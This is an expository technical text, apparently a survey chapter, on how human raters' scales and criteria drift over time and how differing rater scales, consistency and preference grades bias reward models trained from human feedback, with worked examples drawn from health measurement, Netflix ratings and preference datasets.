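In scale drift, a rater starts using the numbers differently but still ranks the answers in the same order. In criteria drift, the rater's standards change, so an answer can fall below one it used to outrank, for a reason the rater could explain. When a rater is tired, their scores cluster in the middle of the scale. These changes overlap in practice, and extending the scale can trigger scale drift.

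### Adding a step and respacing the scale

Suppose someone rates robot clips from 0 to 4. The worst clip so far has a quality of 0.30 and the best 0.90, and the rater divides that range evenly, so each step covers 0.15. Then a much worse clip appears, with a quality of 0.15.

When a clip is worse than any the rater has seen before, the rater can extend the scale by rating it −1, which preserves the meaning of the old labels. Or the rater can keep 0 for the worst clip seen so far and respace the scale, which shifts the labels in between. The table rounds each rating to the nearest whole number.

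| Quality of clip | Rating before the bad clip | After adding −1 | After respacing 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | – | −1 | 0 |
| 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.45 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Either set of new ratings makes sense on its own, but the data still contain the 0 that the rater gave the 0.30 clip at the start. A clip of quality 0.28 rated after the respacing gets a 1, so the worse of the two clips has the higher rating. The inconsistency between old and new ratings is largest near the end of the scale where the range grew and disappears at the other end.

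When a rater adds a new number to the scale, the data don't show whether the old numbers still mean the same thing. If a rater changes the spacing between existing numbers without adding a new one, the change leaves no visible sign in the data.

Kharyal and colleagues suggest that raters could also add classes within a scale to make finer distinctions, or merge classes they no longer need. Splitting "bad" into "bad" and "very bad" is riskier than merging the two, because each clip already rated "bad" could belong to either class, and raters would have to review those clips to decide which.

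### Response shift and the then-test

Health researchers met the same problem, which they call response shift, when they asked patients to rate their own health before and after treatment. *The measurement of response shift in patients with advanced prostate cancer* traces the idea to educational measurement in the 1970s. G. S. Howard and colleagues argued that comparing people's self-ratings before and after an intervention assumes that their internal standard has stayed the same, although the intervention may have changed it.

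Response shift covers changes in people's internal standards (recalibration), values (reprioritisation) and concept of quality of life (reconceptualisation). Recalibration corresponds to scale drift, and the other two to criteria drift. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* points out that people who report on themselves are their own standard. They have no outside standard of known accuracy, like the one a laboratory can use to check a thermometer. The ends of their scale can become more or less extreme, and the intervals between the numbers can change.

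Researchers often use a then-test to detect recalibration. Patients rate their current health, then rate their earlier health again from today's point of view. In *Is there a response shift in generic health-related quality of life*, which followed people for six months after brain tumour surgery, a nurse told patients to judge their earlier health again without trying to remember their old answers. The then-test rating minus the original rating estimates the recalibration. The current rating minus the then-test rating estimates the real change in health, assuming patients used the same standard for both.

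The weakness of the then-test is that patients have to remember how they were. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* (McPhail and Haines, 2010) gives the example of a patient who rates his health 5 out of 10, having rated it 3 six months earlier. Looking back, he would give his earlier health a 9. Comparing the two original ratings shows an improvement of 2 points, while the then-test compares 5 with 9 and shows a decline of 4. But he has forgotten how anxious he was then, and he wrongly recalls having answered 6.

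McPhail and Haines asked 101 older hospital patients to rate their health from 0 to 100. The average rating rose from 63.2 at admission to 72.5 at discharge, an improvement of 9.3 points. In the then-test at discharge, the patients rated their health at admission only 45.7, which makes the improvement 26.7. When asked to recall their original ratings, they gave an average of 47.5, about 16 points too low. After correcting for this error, McPhail and Haines calculated an improvement of 11.0, close to the usual method's 9.3, and attributed much of the difference between the two methods to faulty memory.

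The correction has a problem of its own. Written out, it equals

$$\text{usual change} + (\text{recalled answer} - \text{then-test rating})$$

If patients give the same number to both questions about the past, the corrected change equals the usual change, whether or not their standards have shifted. Patients who have forgotten their old answer may well reconstruct it by judging their earlier health again, which is also what they do in the then-test. The closeness of 11.0 to 9.3 is therefore weak evidence that standards stayed the same.

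*Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a study of knee surgery, states that there is no valid way to separate recalibration from errors of memory. Its researchers counted only differences of at least 10 points on a 100-point scale as meaningful. *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* concludes that the then-test, a retrospective pretest, replaces the biases of a conventional pretest with other biases.

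Developers of reward models have an advantage here. A patient's earlier health is gone, but a rater can watch an old clip again.

### When the rated system improves

A learning system can cause scale drift by getting better. Suppose a rater scores each clip only by where its quality falls between the worst and best clips seen so far, and the worst has a quality of 0. If the best clip early in training has a quality of 0.6, a clip of quality 0.5 sits at 0.83 of the range. Once the agent produces a clip of quality 1, the clip of quality 0.5 sits at 0.5 of the range.

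| Best clip so far | Place of the 0.5 clip in the range | Rating from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 8.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 6.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 5.0 |

This creates a loop in which training on the ratings improves the agent, the improved agent produces better clips, and the better clips lead the rater to give lower ratings for the same quality. A clip of quality 0.7 from late in training gets a 7, lower than the 8.3 that a clip of quality 0.5 got early on.

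The ratings can also hide the agent's progress. If its typical clip is always four fifths as good as its best, a typical clip gets an 8 both early, when its quality is 0.48, and late, when its quality is 0.8. A rater who may extend the scale could avoid this, but only by raising the top number from 10 to 16.7, which would keep the clip of quality 0.5 at 8.3. Adding a single 11 would remove little of the drift.

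These figures are derived from the range principle, not measured. A direct test would have to show people early clips again during live training. Kharyal and colleagues' study with people did not involve this.

### Ratings over months and years

Exam boards have long worried about markers becoming stricter or more lenient. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, cite Congdon and McQueen (2000) and Myford and Wolfe (2009) for the finding that raters differ in severity and that each rater's severity drifts. Exam scripts are well suited to studying this because a board can send the same script to a second marker or back to the first. Comparing the marks can show whether low scores come from a stricter marker or weaker candidates.

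Netflix released more than 100 million film ratings from about 480,000 customers for a prediction contest, covering the end of 1999 to the end of 2005. Koren (2009) reports in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* that the average rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to above 3.6 in early 2004. A change to the website could have altered how people used the stars, or customers could have started to find films they liked better. The average alone can't distinguish scale drift from a change in what people watched.

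Koren modelled changes in individual customers as well. In a simplified form, the predicted rating by customer $u$ of film $i$ on day $t$ is

$$\hat{y} = \mu + b_u(t) + c_u(t)\, b_i(t)$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $b_u(t)$ is the customer's leniency that day, $b_i(t)$ is how far the film is above or below average, and $c_u(t)$ is how widely the customer spreads ratings that day. In Koren's example, the average is 3.7, *Titanic* is 0.5 better than average and a critical customer called Joe rates 0.3 below average. With $c_u$ at 1, the prediction is 3.9, and a film 0.5 below average gets 2.9. If Joe becomes 0.2 stricter one day and spreads his ratings twice as widely, the predictions become 4.2 and 2.2.

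Koren added these parts one at a time and measured the typical prediction error in stars.

| What the model allows to change over time | Error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9799 |
| Films' popularity | 0.9771 |
| Also a gradual change in each customer's leniency | 0.9731 |
| Also a separate leniency for each customer and day | 0.9605 |
| Also the spread of each customer's ratings | 0.9555 |

Modeling day-to-day changes in leniency reduced the error about three times as much as modeling gradual ones. The total improvement brought this simple model's error close to that of Netflix's own recommender, 0.9514. Koren also found that the ratings a customer gives on one day tend to cluster around a single value.

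Scale drift would change the level and spread of a person's ratings. The model detects such changes but can't determine whether scale drift caused them. Koren lists several other explanations, including the customer's mood, the influence of other recent ratings, and another household member using the account.

### Changes in what counts as good

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "criteria drift". Nine people with programming experience used a tool called EvalGen to build automatic checks for a language model's output. For most of them, the model's task was to extract names and other entities from 100 tweets. They graded outputs with a thumbs up or down, and the tool searched for checks that agreed with their grades.

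Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two people, for example, had asked for every entity to be a proper noun and at first rejected any output that broke this rule. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another participant had to rethink whether a hashtag could count as an entity, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

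The study identifies criteria drift more directly than any set of ratings could, because the researchers watched people work and heard their reasons. It doesn't show how common or large the drift is among paid annotators. Moving from "all" to "most" is also hard to classify, because it changes the criterion, but in the grades alone it would look as if the rater had applied the same criterion more leniently.

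Shankar and colleagues argue that any change to a model or its instructions can cause criteria drift, because people's criteria depend on the outputs they see. As a system improves, raters could therefore change their criteria as well as their scales. For example, once every answer is factually correct, a rater may start to care about tone.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful work could also shift what raters reward, for instance towards answers that offer quick emotional validation. In their version of the Bradley-Terry model, an answer's reward depends on both the answer and the rater's state of mind.

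Suppose raters in a normal state give a factual answer a reward 1 higher than a soothing one, and raters under strain do the reverse. Raters then prefer the factual answer 73 per cent of the time in a normal state and 27 per cent of the time under strain. If they made 40 per cent of the judgements under strain, they would prefer the factual answer 55 per cent of the time overall, and a reward model would learn a difference of only about 0.19. Collecting more judgements under the same conditions would make that estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 1.

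This is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk did not measure the effect. If the effect exists, it would be a form of criteria drift, and comparisons would not prevent it. Existing datasets are of limited help because they usually don't record what raters had seen before, how long they had worked or when they took breaks.

### Fatigue and inattention

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled the sentiment of tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Over seven batches of 500 tweets, the students' agreement fell from 0.92 to 0.60, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets to between 1.7 and 1.9, most clearly for two of the students.

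Falling agreement could also mean that each student's standards had drifted in a different direction. The longer runs of the same label suggest inattention, although a batch with more neutral tweets would also produce longer runs. Agreement was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for those they labelled more than a day apart. But the students also spread their work over more days in the later batches, when exams and deadlines were close, so the effects of time apart and fatigue are hard to separate. The students labelled faster over time, but they sped up mostly well before the sharpest fall in agreement.

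Fatigue is easier to identify when the right answer is known. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) examined a public set of image labels and found nine annotators who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points from the first half of a session to the second. The researchers chose these nine because their accuracy fell, so the figure doesn't describe a typical annotator.

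Mou and colleagues also cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7 per cent in the early morning to 71.7 per cent in the late morning. This could be due to fatigue, or to something like scale drift, with radiologists becoming readier to call a scan suspicious. That shift would also lead them to catch more cancers, so one would need the share of cancers caught to distinguish it from fatigue.

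Most ratings of clips or answers cannot be checked against a correct value, but developers can include a few items on which careful raters rarely disagree, such as a clip of a robot that immediately falls over. A high rating for that clip suggests inattention, because a rater who had only become more lenient would still rate it near the bottom of the scale.

### Drift that all raters share

Comparing raters can reveal a drift in only one rater's scale, but if everyone's scale drifts in the same direction, the ratings look exactly as they would if the items had changed. Zhang and Esposito's study of an AI agent that conducts job interviews shows both situations.

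Reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches between March and August 2026, using a checklist with nine categories. Reviewer A scored part of every batch. Reviewer B joined in May and scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than A on average. B's lower scores pulled down the overall average while the agent was improving, so the raw scores rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month. After adjusting for who scored each interview, the rise was 0.102 a month. A's scores alone rose by 0.124 a month.

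The nine batches that both reviewers scored also provide a test for scale drift. B was stricter than A in all nine, but the gap varied between 0.53 and 0.90 standard deviations, more than chance would easily explain. Unless one of them got harder interviews in some batches, at least one reviewer's scale changed. The gap showed no steady trend, so this change can't account for the agent's improvement.

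The comparison can't detect a change that A and B shared. Zhang and Esposito treat a score as the sum of the agent's state at the time, $\theta_t$, the reviewer's severity, $\gamma_r$, and noise. If every reviewer becomes more lenient by $d_t$, the expected score is

$$\theta_t + (\gamma_r + d_t) = (\theta_t + d_t) + \gamma_r$$

The left side describes an unchanged agent with more lenient reviewers, and the right side describes a better agent with unchanged reviewers. Both cases produce the same scores, and would even with a hundred reviewers. Zhang and Esposito therefore have to assume that the reviewers' shared standard did not change.

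Evidence from outside the ratings can make that assumption more plausible. Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10 per cent a month relative to tickets about technical problems, which suggests that the agent did improve. But the mix of candidates changed over the summer, and the later candidates may have been less likely to complain.

Reviewers also scored their overall impression of each interview from 1 to 10, and these scores are weak evidence that an improving system raises people's standards. A's checklist scores rose by 0.124 standard deviations a month, while A's impression scores rose by only 0.037, which is within one standard error of zero. Rising expectations would affect an overall impression more than a checklist item such as whether the video froze. But the impressions may also have reflected faults that the checklist didn't cover.

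### Rating old items again

Having raters score old items again can separate the two explanations. Suppose new clips get an average rating of 6.0 in January and 6.8 in June. In June the raters also rate a sample of the January clips again, giving them an average of 5.5 instead of 6.0. The raters have become stricter by half a point, and the agent has improved by 6.8 − 5.5 = 1.3 points on the June scale, not by the 0.8-point difference between the raw averages. If the old clips had also averaged 6.8 in June, the whole apparent improvement would have been drift. The subtraction is the same as in the then-test, but the raters can see the old clips instead of relying on memory.

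*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* used hidden repeats of this kind. The two annotators labelled uses of the phrase "rather than" as annoying or legitimate. In each of two batches, 40 items that an annotator saw early came up again later under new identifiers. One annotator gave the same label both times to 61 of the 80 repeated items, and the other did so for 67 of 80. Few labels changed to or from "annoying".

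The second annotator's share of "annoying" labels for papers from 2026 nevertheless rose from 5.6 per cent in the first batch to 10.0 per cent in the second. Items were repeated only within their own batch, so the repeats can't show whether the annotator had become more sensitive or the second batch was more annoying. Testing for drift between batches would have required repeating items from the first batch in the second.

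Repeats can also reveal inconsistency in comparisons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68 per cent of 75 cases. Criteria drift, inattention or a near tie could reverse a preference, but scale drift can't, because it keeps the order of the answers. Some people may also have switched to "about the same". Judgements of "slightly better" were the least reliable, so the researchers tested their models only on pairs that people had called "much better".

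Some raters may have no stable judgement to begin with. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched a public feedback dataset for exchanges that the same annotator had rated more than once. In 44 cases, the annotator's ratings of identical exchanges differed by 15 to 90 points. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers concluded that in 25 of these cases the annotator had no real preference, since a routine greeting gives little reason for one.

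Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases for their large differences, so the cases don't show how often people are inconsistent. Among 683 pairs of identical or nearly identical exchanges, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20 per cent of pairs. The researchers didn't test whether later ratings were higher or lower than earlier ones, so they could identify inconsistency but not drift. They add that more widely used feedback datasets lack the repeated items needed even to check for inconsistency in this way.

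A changed rating can also be an improvement. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled attempts at social influence in the same texts before and after a long annotation project. Their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged only 0.44, where 1 is perfect, but perfect agreement would have meant that they had learned nothing. Experts agreed with each other slightly more after the project (0.41, up from 0.38), while non-experts did not. This is weak evidence that some of the experts' criteria drift was learning.

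To detect drift, repeated items should be ones that raters first rated well before the suspected change. They should cover the whole scale, because raters who respace their scale after a very bad clip mostly change their low ratings. Raters shouldn't recognise the repeats, since people may repeat an old rating on purpose. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study twice mentioned giving an output a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades. The repeats should also be a small share of the session, or the old clips will change the context for the ratings.

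The number of repeated clips needed to detect drift depends on how consistent raters are. If a rater's two ratings of the same clip typically differ by 1.5 points even without drift, 36 repeated clips give an estimate of the average change with a standard error of 0.25 points. This is enough to detect a drift of half a point, but not much less. Repeating a few clips shortly after the first rating would show how much ratings vary without drift.

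Developers can also show raters pairs of old clips side by side. If a rater still prefers the same clip in each pair but now gives both lower numbers, the scale has probably moved. If the rater's choices have changed in a consistent direction, such as towards slower and safer movements, the rater's criteria have probably changed.

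## What differing scales do to a reward model

Repeated items can reveal a change in one rater's scale. But most reward models learn from many raters, whose scales differ from the start. The harm depends on which raters judged which items and on how the developer trains the model.

### Offsets and slopes

The simplest response function is a straight line. Rater $i$ gives an item of judged quality $s$ the number

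$$y = a_i + b_i s + e$$

The offset $a_i$ is the number the rater gives to a quality of 0, the slope $b_i$ is how many points the rater adds as quality rises from 0 to 1, and $e$ is random noise.

Suppose rater A uses a scale from 0 to 4 and rater B uses one from 0 to 9. Both use their full scale, so their offsets are 0 and their slopes are 4 and 9. A rates an answer of quality 0.80, rounding 3.2 to 3. B rates an answer of quality 0.45, rounding 4.05 to 4. A model trained on the pooled ratings learns from these two that the worse answer is better. Dividing each rating by the length of its scale gives 0.75 and 0.44, which restores the correct order.

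The division works because A's 4 and B's 9 stand for the same quality, and because the developer knows where both scales end. With self-made scales, the developer may have only the ratings. Treating the lowest and highest number each rater gave as the ends of the scale can misorder answers when a rater saw only good ones. Suppose the answers A saw had qualities between 0.70 and 0.95. All of A's ratings are then 3 or 4, and rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 turns every 3 into a 0, which puts the answer of quality 0.80 below B's answer again. Subtracting each rater's average and dividing by the standard deviation has the same flaw, since it gives A's good answers the same average as B's mixed ones.

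Extending a scale can also distort ratings that are divided by scale length. If A adds a 5 for an exceptional answer and the developer now divides by 5, A's old 3 falls from 0.75 to 0.60. B's 6 for an answer of quality 0.70 is 0.67 after division, so it now ranks above A's 3. If A's old numbers have kept their meaning, the developer should keep dividing by 4, which makes the new rating 1.25.

### When offsets are noise and when they are bias

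Regression on pooled ratings estimates the average rating of items with given features $x$, such as the words of the prompt and the answer. If raters agree about quality, that average is

$$E[y \mid x] = E[a \mid x] + E[b \mid x]\, s(x)$$

When the developer assigns items to raters at random, the average offset and slope are the same for every kind of item. If A and B each rate half the answers, the model learns $6.5s$, which gives 5.2 for the answer of quality 0.80 and 2.9 for the one of quality 0.45. This order is correct, although the two ratings in the example were in the reverse order.

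The differences between raters still add noise. Suppose a single rater's ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point around the line, and offsets have a standard deviation of 1.5 points between raters. Ratings from randomly chosen raters then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2 + 1.5^2} \approx 1.8$ points, so the developer needs 3.25 times as many ratings to get the same precision as without the differences in offset.

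The effect of rater offsets also depends on what the developer randomises. Suppose 20 raters judge 1,000 answers about cooking and 1,000 about programming, with one rating per answer. If each answer goes to a random rater, the offsets cause a typical error of about 0.07 points in the difference between the two topics. If the developer instead randomly assigns ten raters to each topic, the typical error is 0.67 points, because only ten offsets average out per topic, however many answers are rated.

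Bias arises when the choice of rater depends on the item. For two groups of items, $g$ and $h$, the learned rewards of equally good items then differ by

$$(\bar a_g - \bar a_h) + (\bar b_g - \bar b_h)\, s$$

and collecting more ratings in the same way only makes the model more certain of the wrong difference.

How much this hurts depends on what separates the groups. Suppose strict raters judge all the medical answers and lenient ones all the poems. A language model doesn't get to answer a medical question with a poem, so a lower offset for medicine may be harmless. The formula for the ideal trained model, which Liu and colleagues give in their survey, makes this precise:

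$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$$

Here $y$ is an answer to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, and $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. Adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to one prompt multiplies every term by the same factor, which cancels. A slope doesn't cancel, so training is stronger on the topic whose raters spread their numbers more widely. If two answers were equally likely before training and differ in quality by 0.2, then with $\tau = 1$ the trained model picks the better one 69 per cent of the time with A's slope of 4 and 86 per cent of the time with B's slope of 9.

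Differing scales distort the reward model more when each group of raters scores a different model version, because the reward model can then have to rank answers from both versions to the same prompt. Suppose one group rates version 1 answers at 4 times their quality, and a more lenient group rates version 2 answers the same way but adds 1 point. A version 1 answer of quality 0.8 gets 3.2, while a version 2 answer of quality 0.6 gets 3.4. If version 2 writes more bullet points, the reward model can learn to add a point for bullet points, and training will then produce more of them.

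Drift can create the same match with only one rater. A rater who becomes stricter as a robot improves gives lower ratings to movements that only the later, more skilled robot makes, so the reward model undervalues those movements.

### How each training method copes

The table shows what happens to five training methods when raters agree about quality and each rater's scores at any given time are in the right order.

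| Training method | Different offsets | Different slopes | Uneven steps | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on pooled ratings | Noise with random assignment, otherwise bias | Noise with random assignment, otherwise bias | Order survives random assignment, but the spacing is a blend | Bias if the items change over time |
| Ranking within one rater | Survives | Survives | Survives, but the spacing is lost | Survives only if the rater gave the ratings close together |
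| Pairs built from one rater's ratings | Survives | Order survives, but consistency may differ | Survives, but equal ratings give no pair | Survives only if the rater gave both ratings close together |
| Direct comparisons | Survives | Returns as differing consistency | Survives | Survives scale drift, but not criteria drift |
| Graded preferences | Survives | Returns as differing use of "much better" | Returns as uneven grades | Direction survives scale drift, but strength doesn't |

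Ranking within one rater, as in Kharyal and colleagues' loss, avoids comparing one person's numbers with another's. Building pairs also avoids this if the developer takes two answers that the same person rated and treats the one with the higher number as the winner. The rater's offset cancels when one rating is subtracted from the other, and a positive slope can't change the sign of the difference.

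The slope leaves a trace, however. If a rater's noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the better of two items gets the higher number with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{b\,(s_1 - s_2)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a quality gap of 0.2 and noise of 1 point, this is 71 per cent for A and 90 per cent for B. If B's noise were also 9/4 as large as A's, the two percentages would be equal. What counts is therefore how widely a rater spreads the numbers relative to the noise in them.

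Raters who use fewer classes also produce fewer usable pairs. Someone who spreads items evenly over two classes gives equal ratings to half of all pairs, while someone who uses ten classes does so for only a tenth. Both may have done the same amount of work, but the second contributes 1.8 times as many usable pairs.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

HelpSteer2-Preference compares these methods in practice, though only with a common scale. Wang and colleagues had three to five annotators rate both answers in each pair on five-step scales, then choose the better one and say whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The preferences correlated strongly with the differences in helpfulness ratings (0.90).

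The near tie between regression and Bradley-Terry training on RewardBench depended on weighting each comparison by its strength. Without this weighting, the Bradley-Terry model's score dropped from 92.7 to 91.5. Training on ratings first and then on weighted comparisons gave the best results, scoring 93.7, or 94.1 after a further step that extrapolates the model's parameters.

Training in the opposite order, on comparisons first and ratings second, gave only 92.2. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in scale. Bradley-Terry rewards spread far beyond the range of the ratings, so a model trained on comparisons first makes very large errors when it starts predicting ratings.

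The group also tested pairs built from the ratings. Training the regression model further on these pairs gave 92.9, against 93.7 with direct comparisons. This test slightly favours the comparisons, because they were new information, while the regression model had already learned from the ratings used to build the pairs. A cleaner test used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs without a separate reward model. On AlpacaEval, where another language model judges the answers, training on direct comparisons raised the score from 38.1 to 40.4, while training on the built pairs lowered it to 32.6. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts, both kinds of training lowered the score, from 55.7 to 52.8 with comparisons and to 47.7 with built pairs.

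Preference pairs built from ratings may be weaker because a five-step scale hides many preferences, as the consistent preferences between equally rated answers suggest. But the direct comparisons had also been strictly filtered. Agreement on the raw preferences was only 0.489. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements of each pair, then dropped pairs where those three were more than two steps apart or their average rounded to zero. Selecting for agreement in this way necessarily raised the figure, which reached 0.878.

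The filter improved the reward model. Keeping the pairs with a wide spread lowered its score from 93.7 to 92.7, and using all the judgements lowered it to 92.3. But such a filter can't distinguish a careless annotator from one who says "much better" more readily than the others, and it can discard the judgements of both.

### Scale differences as choice consistency

A rater who only picks the better of two answers has no offset or slope, but raters differ in how reliably they pick the one with the higher reward. To allow for this, researchers multiply the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by a number for each rater:

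$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta_i (r(A) - r(B))}}$$

For a reward gap of 1, a rater with $\beta = 0.5$ picks the better answer 62 per cent of the time, and one with $\beta = 2$ picks it 88 per cent of the time. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) varies the consistency of simulated raters. Halving every reward gap in that paper lowers raters' accuracy on a pair from 90 per cent to 75 per cent. The paper's method handled a slight loss of consistency in a small grid world but did worse when the gaps were halved.

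In this formula $\beta$ acts as a slope. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) points out that the data depend only on the product of $\beta$ and the reward gap. A gap of 2 with $\beta = 0.5$ and a gap of 1 with $\beta = 1$ both predict 73 per cent, so multiplying all the rewards by a constant and dividing every $\beta$ by it leaves the predictions unchanged. The sign of $\beta$ can also be ambiguous. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives a negative value to annotators who systematically choose the worse item, and notes that in an earlier model of this kind, reversing all the signs and all the scores together left the predictions unchanged. Pairs built from ratings would produce a negative $\beta$ for someone who thought that 1 was the top of the scale.

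Pooling raters with different values of $\beta$ distorts the spacing of rewards even when the developer assigns pairs at random. Suppose half the raters have a $\beta$ of 0.5 and half have 2. When the true gap is 1, they pick the better answer 75 per cent of the time on average, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model estimates a gap of 1.1. When the true gap is 4, the average is 94 per cent and the estimate is 2.8. The second estimate is only two and a half times the first, although the true gap is four times as large. If the more consistent raters, with a $\beta$ of 2, all work on one topic and the rest on another, the first topic's estimated gaps are four times as large for the same true gaps. That topic then gets stronger training, just as it would with a steeper slope.

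In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) estimated such differences from real ratings in PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries scored answers from several language models. They turned each person's scores for answers to the same prompt into pairs, 42,306 in all, and fitted one reward function for everybody and a $\beta$ that depends on the person's background. To separate $\beta$ from the reward function, they fixed the weight of one background feature at 1, which sets the unit for the other weights.

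$\beta$ was 0.28 higher than the reference group's among people aged 55 to 64, and 0.20 higher among people somewhat familiar with language models. It was 0.08 lower among those unsure whether they had used such models directly, and only 0.01 higher among people fluent in English. Increasing $\beta$ from 1 to 1.28 raises a person's chance of picking an answer whose reward is higher by 1 from 73 to 78 per cent.

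Liu, Lu and Sun call this quantity rationality, but a low $\beta$ can have other causes. Since the pairs come from scores, a person who spreads their scores narrowly relative to their noise will have a low $\beta$ however carefully they think. A careful person whose tastes differ from the majority's will also have a low $\beta$, because the model has only one reward function. The reported confidence intervals, such as 0.277 to 0.289 for the oldest of these groups, are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if the pairs were independent, although many come from the same person.

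Using a single $\beta$ per person is also a simplification. Liu and colleagues note that an annotator may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less reliable on others. If so, even one rater's comparisons will stretch the rewards for some topics and shrink them for others.

### What counts as "much better"

Asking raters how much better one answer is than another reintroduces their individual scales more directly. Two raters may prefer the same answer and see the same gap in quality, but one calls it "slightly better" and the other "much better". The usual training methods turn this difference in wording into a difference in the learned reward or in how much each rating influences the model.

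A margin loss subtracts the stated strength, from 1 to 3, from the predicted gap before calculating the Bradley-Terry penalty. If the model predicts a gap of 1, the penalty is 0.69 for a rating of "slightly better" and 2.13 for "much better", so the second rating pushes the rewards much further apart. The weighted loss that worked best for Wang and colleagues instead multiplies the ordinary penalty by the strength, giving penalties of 0.31 and 0.94 for the same two ratings. One rater who says "much better" then counts as much as three who say "slightly better". Soft labels assign each phrase a probability. If "significantly better" means 95 per cent and "slightly better" means 75 per cent, the loss is lowest at predicted gaps of 2.9 and 1.1, respectively.

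Some developers use the strength of each preference to decide which judgements to keep. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Llama 3 team collected four grades of preference but trained only on the top two, which it treated as the same. An annotator who rarely goes beyond "slightly better" out of caution would have almost no influence on such a model.

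For example, HelpSteer3-Preference used two vendors, and one vendor's annotators gave stronger grades than the other's. With the weighted loss, a typical pair from that vendor would count about twice as much as a pair with a grade of 1. Since the vendors handled different prompts, the weighting would favour some topics over others.

Liu, Pan and colleagues state a condition under which grades from different scales can be pooled without biasing the reward model. Each grade stands for a share of people who would prefer the first answer, and a rater's grades must equal the true share on average. Suppose 80 per cent of people prefer the first answer. Raters who can say only "better" (worth 1) or "worse" (worth 0) should then choose "better" 80 per cent of the time. Raters who can also say "same" (worth 0.5) could choose "better" 60 per cent of the time and "same" 40 per cent, which also averages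 0.8. Grades from scales that raters made themselves could be pooled too if they met this condition.

To bring annotators closer to this condition, they suggest defining "slightly better" to mean that 75 per cent of people would prefer the answer. In their experiments, finer grades helped most on unfamiliar data. A small Llama model got 76.7 per cent of RewardBench right after training on two grades, 80.2 per cent after three and 81.0 per cent after five. But they generated the grades from another reward model in a way that satisfies the condition exactly. The experiment therefore shows the value of finer grades when everyone uses them correctly, which human raters may not do.

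Learning the grades' meaning from the data avoids having to choose it in advance. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, treat each grade as an interval of the reward gap and estimate the thresholds between intervals along with the rewards. With thresholds $\zeta_k$, the probability of a positive grade $k$ is

$$P(k) = \sigma(\zeta_{k+1} - \Delta r) - \sigma(\zeta_k - \Delta r)$$

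where $\Delta r$ is the reward gap and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$. There is no threshold above the top grade, so its first term is 1. Suppose "slightly better" starts at a gap of 0.5, "better" at 1.5 and "much better" at 3. For a pair with a gap of 2, the formula gives "better" a probability of 35 per cent, "much better" 27 per cent and "slightly better" 20 per cent. The remaining 18 per cent goes to a tie or to the other answer.

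The method made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for ordinary Bradley-Terry training on the same HelpSteer2 data. Its best version, which uses the same thresholds in both directions, beat all three alternative losses (margin, weighted and soft-label) in only 7 of 12 combinations of dataset, language model and benchmark, with one training run for each.

Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the average reward gap on wrongly ranked pairs fell from 3.8 to 0.5, and conclude that the remaining errors are much milder. Some of that fall may only reflect a smaller reward scale. Their method penalizes large thresholds, which also keeps the rewards small, while ordinary Bradley-Terry training had no such penalty. They added it because, once the model fits the training data, multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by a constant above 1 lowers the loss further. A fair comparison would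 divide each model's average gap on wrongly ranked pairs by its typical gap.

Their test with shifted grades is closer to the problem of differing scales. They moved between 25 and 100 per cent of the grades by one step, and the RewardBench score stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the original grades. The thresholds can move to offset a shift that affects all the data. Shifting only some grades is like mixing grades from strict and generous raters who were assigned pairs at random. But all raters share one set of thresholds, so if the generous raters had judged all the programming answers, the model could still have learned larger gaps for programming.

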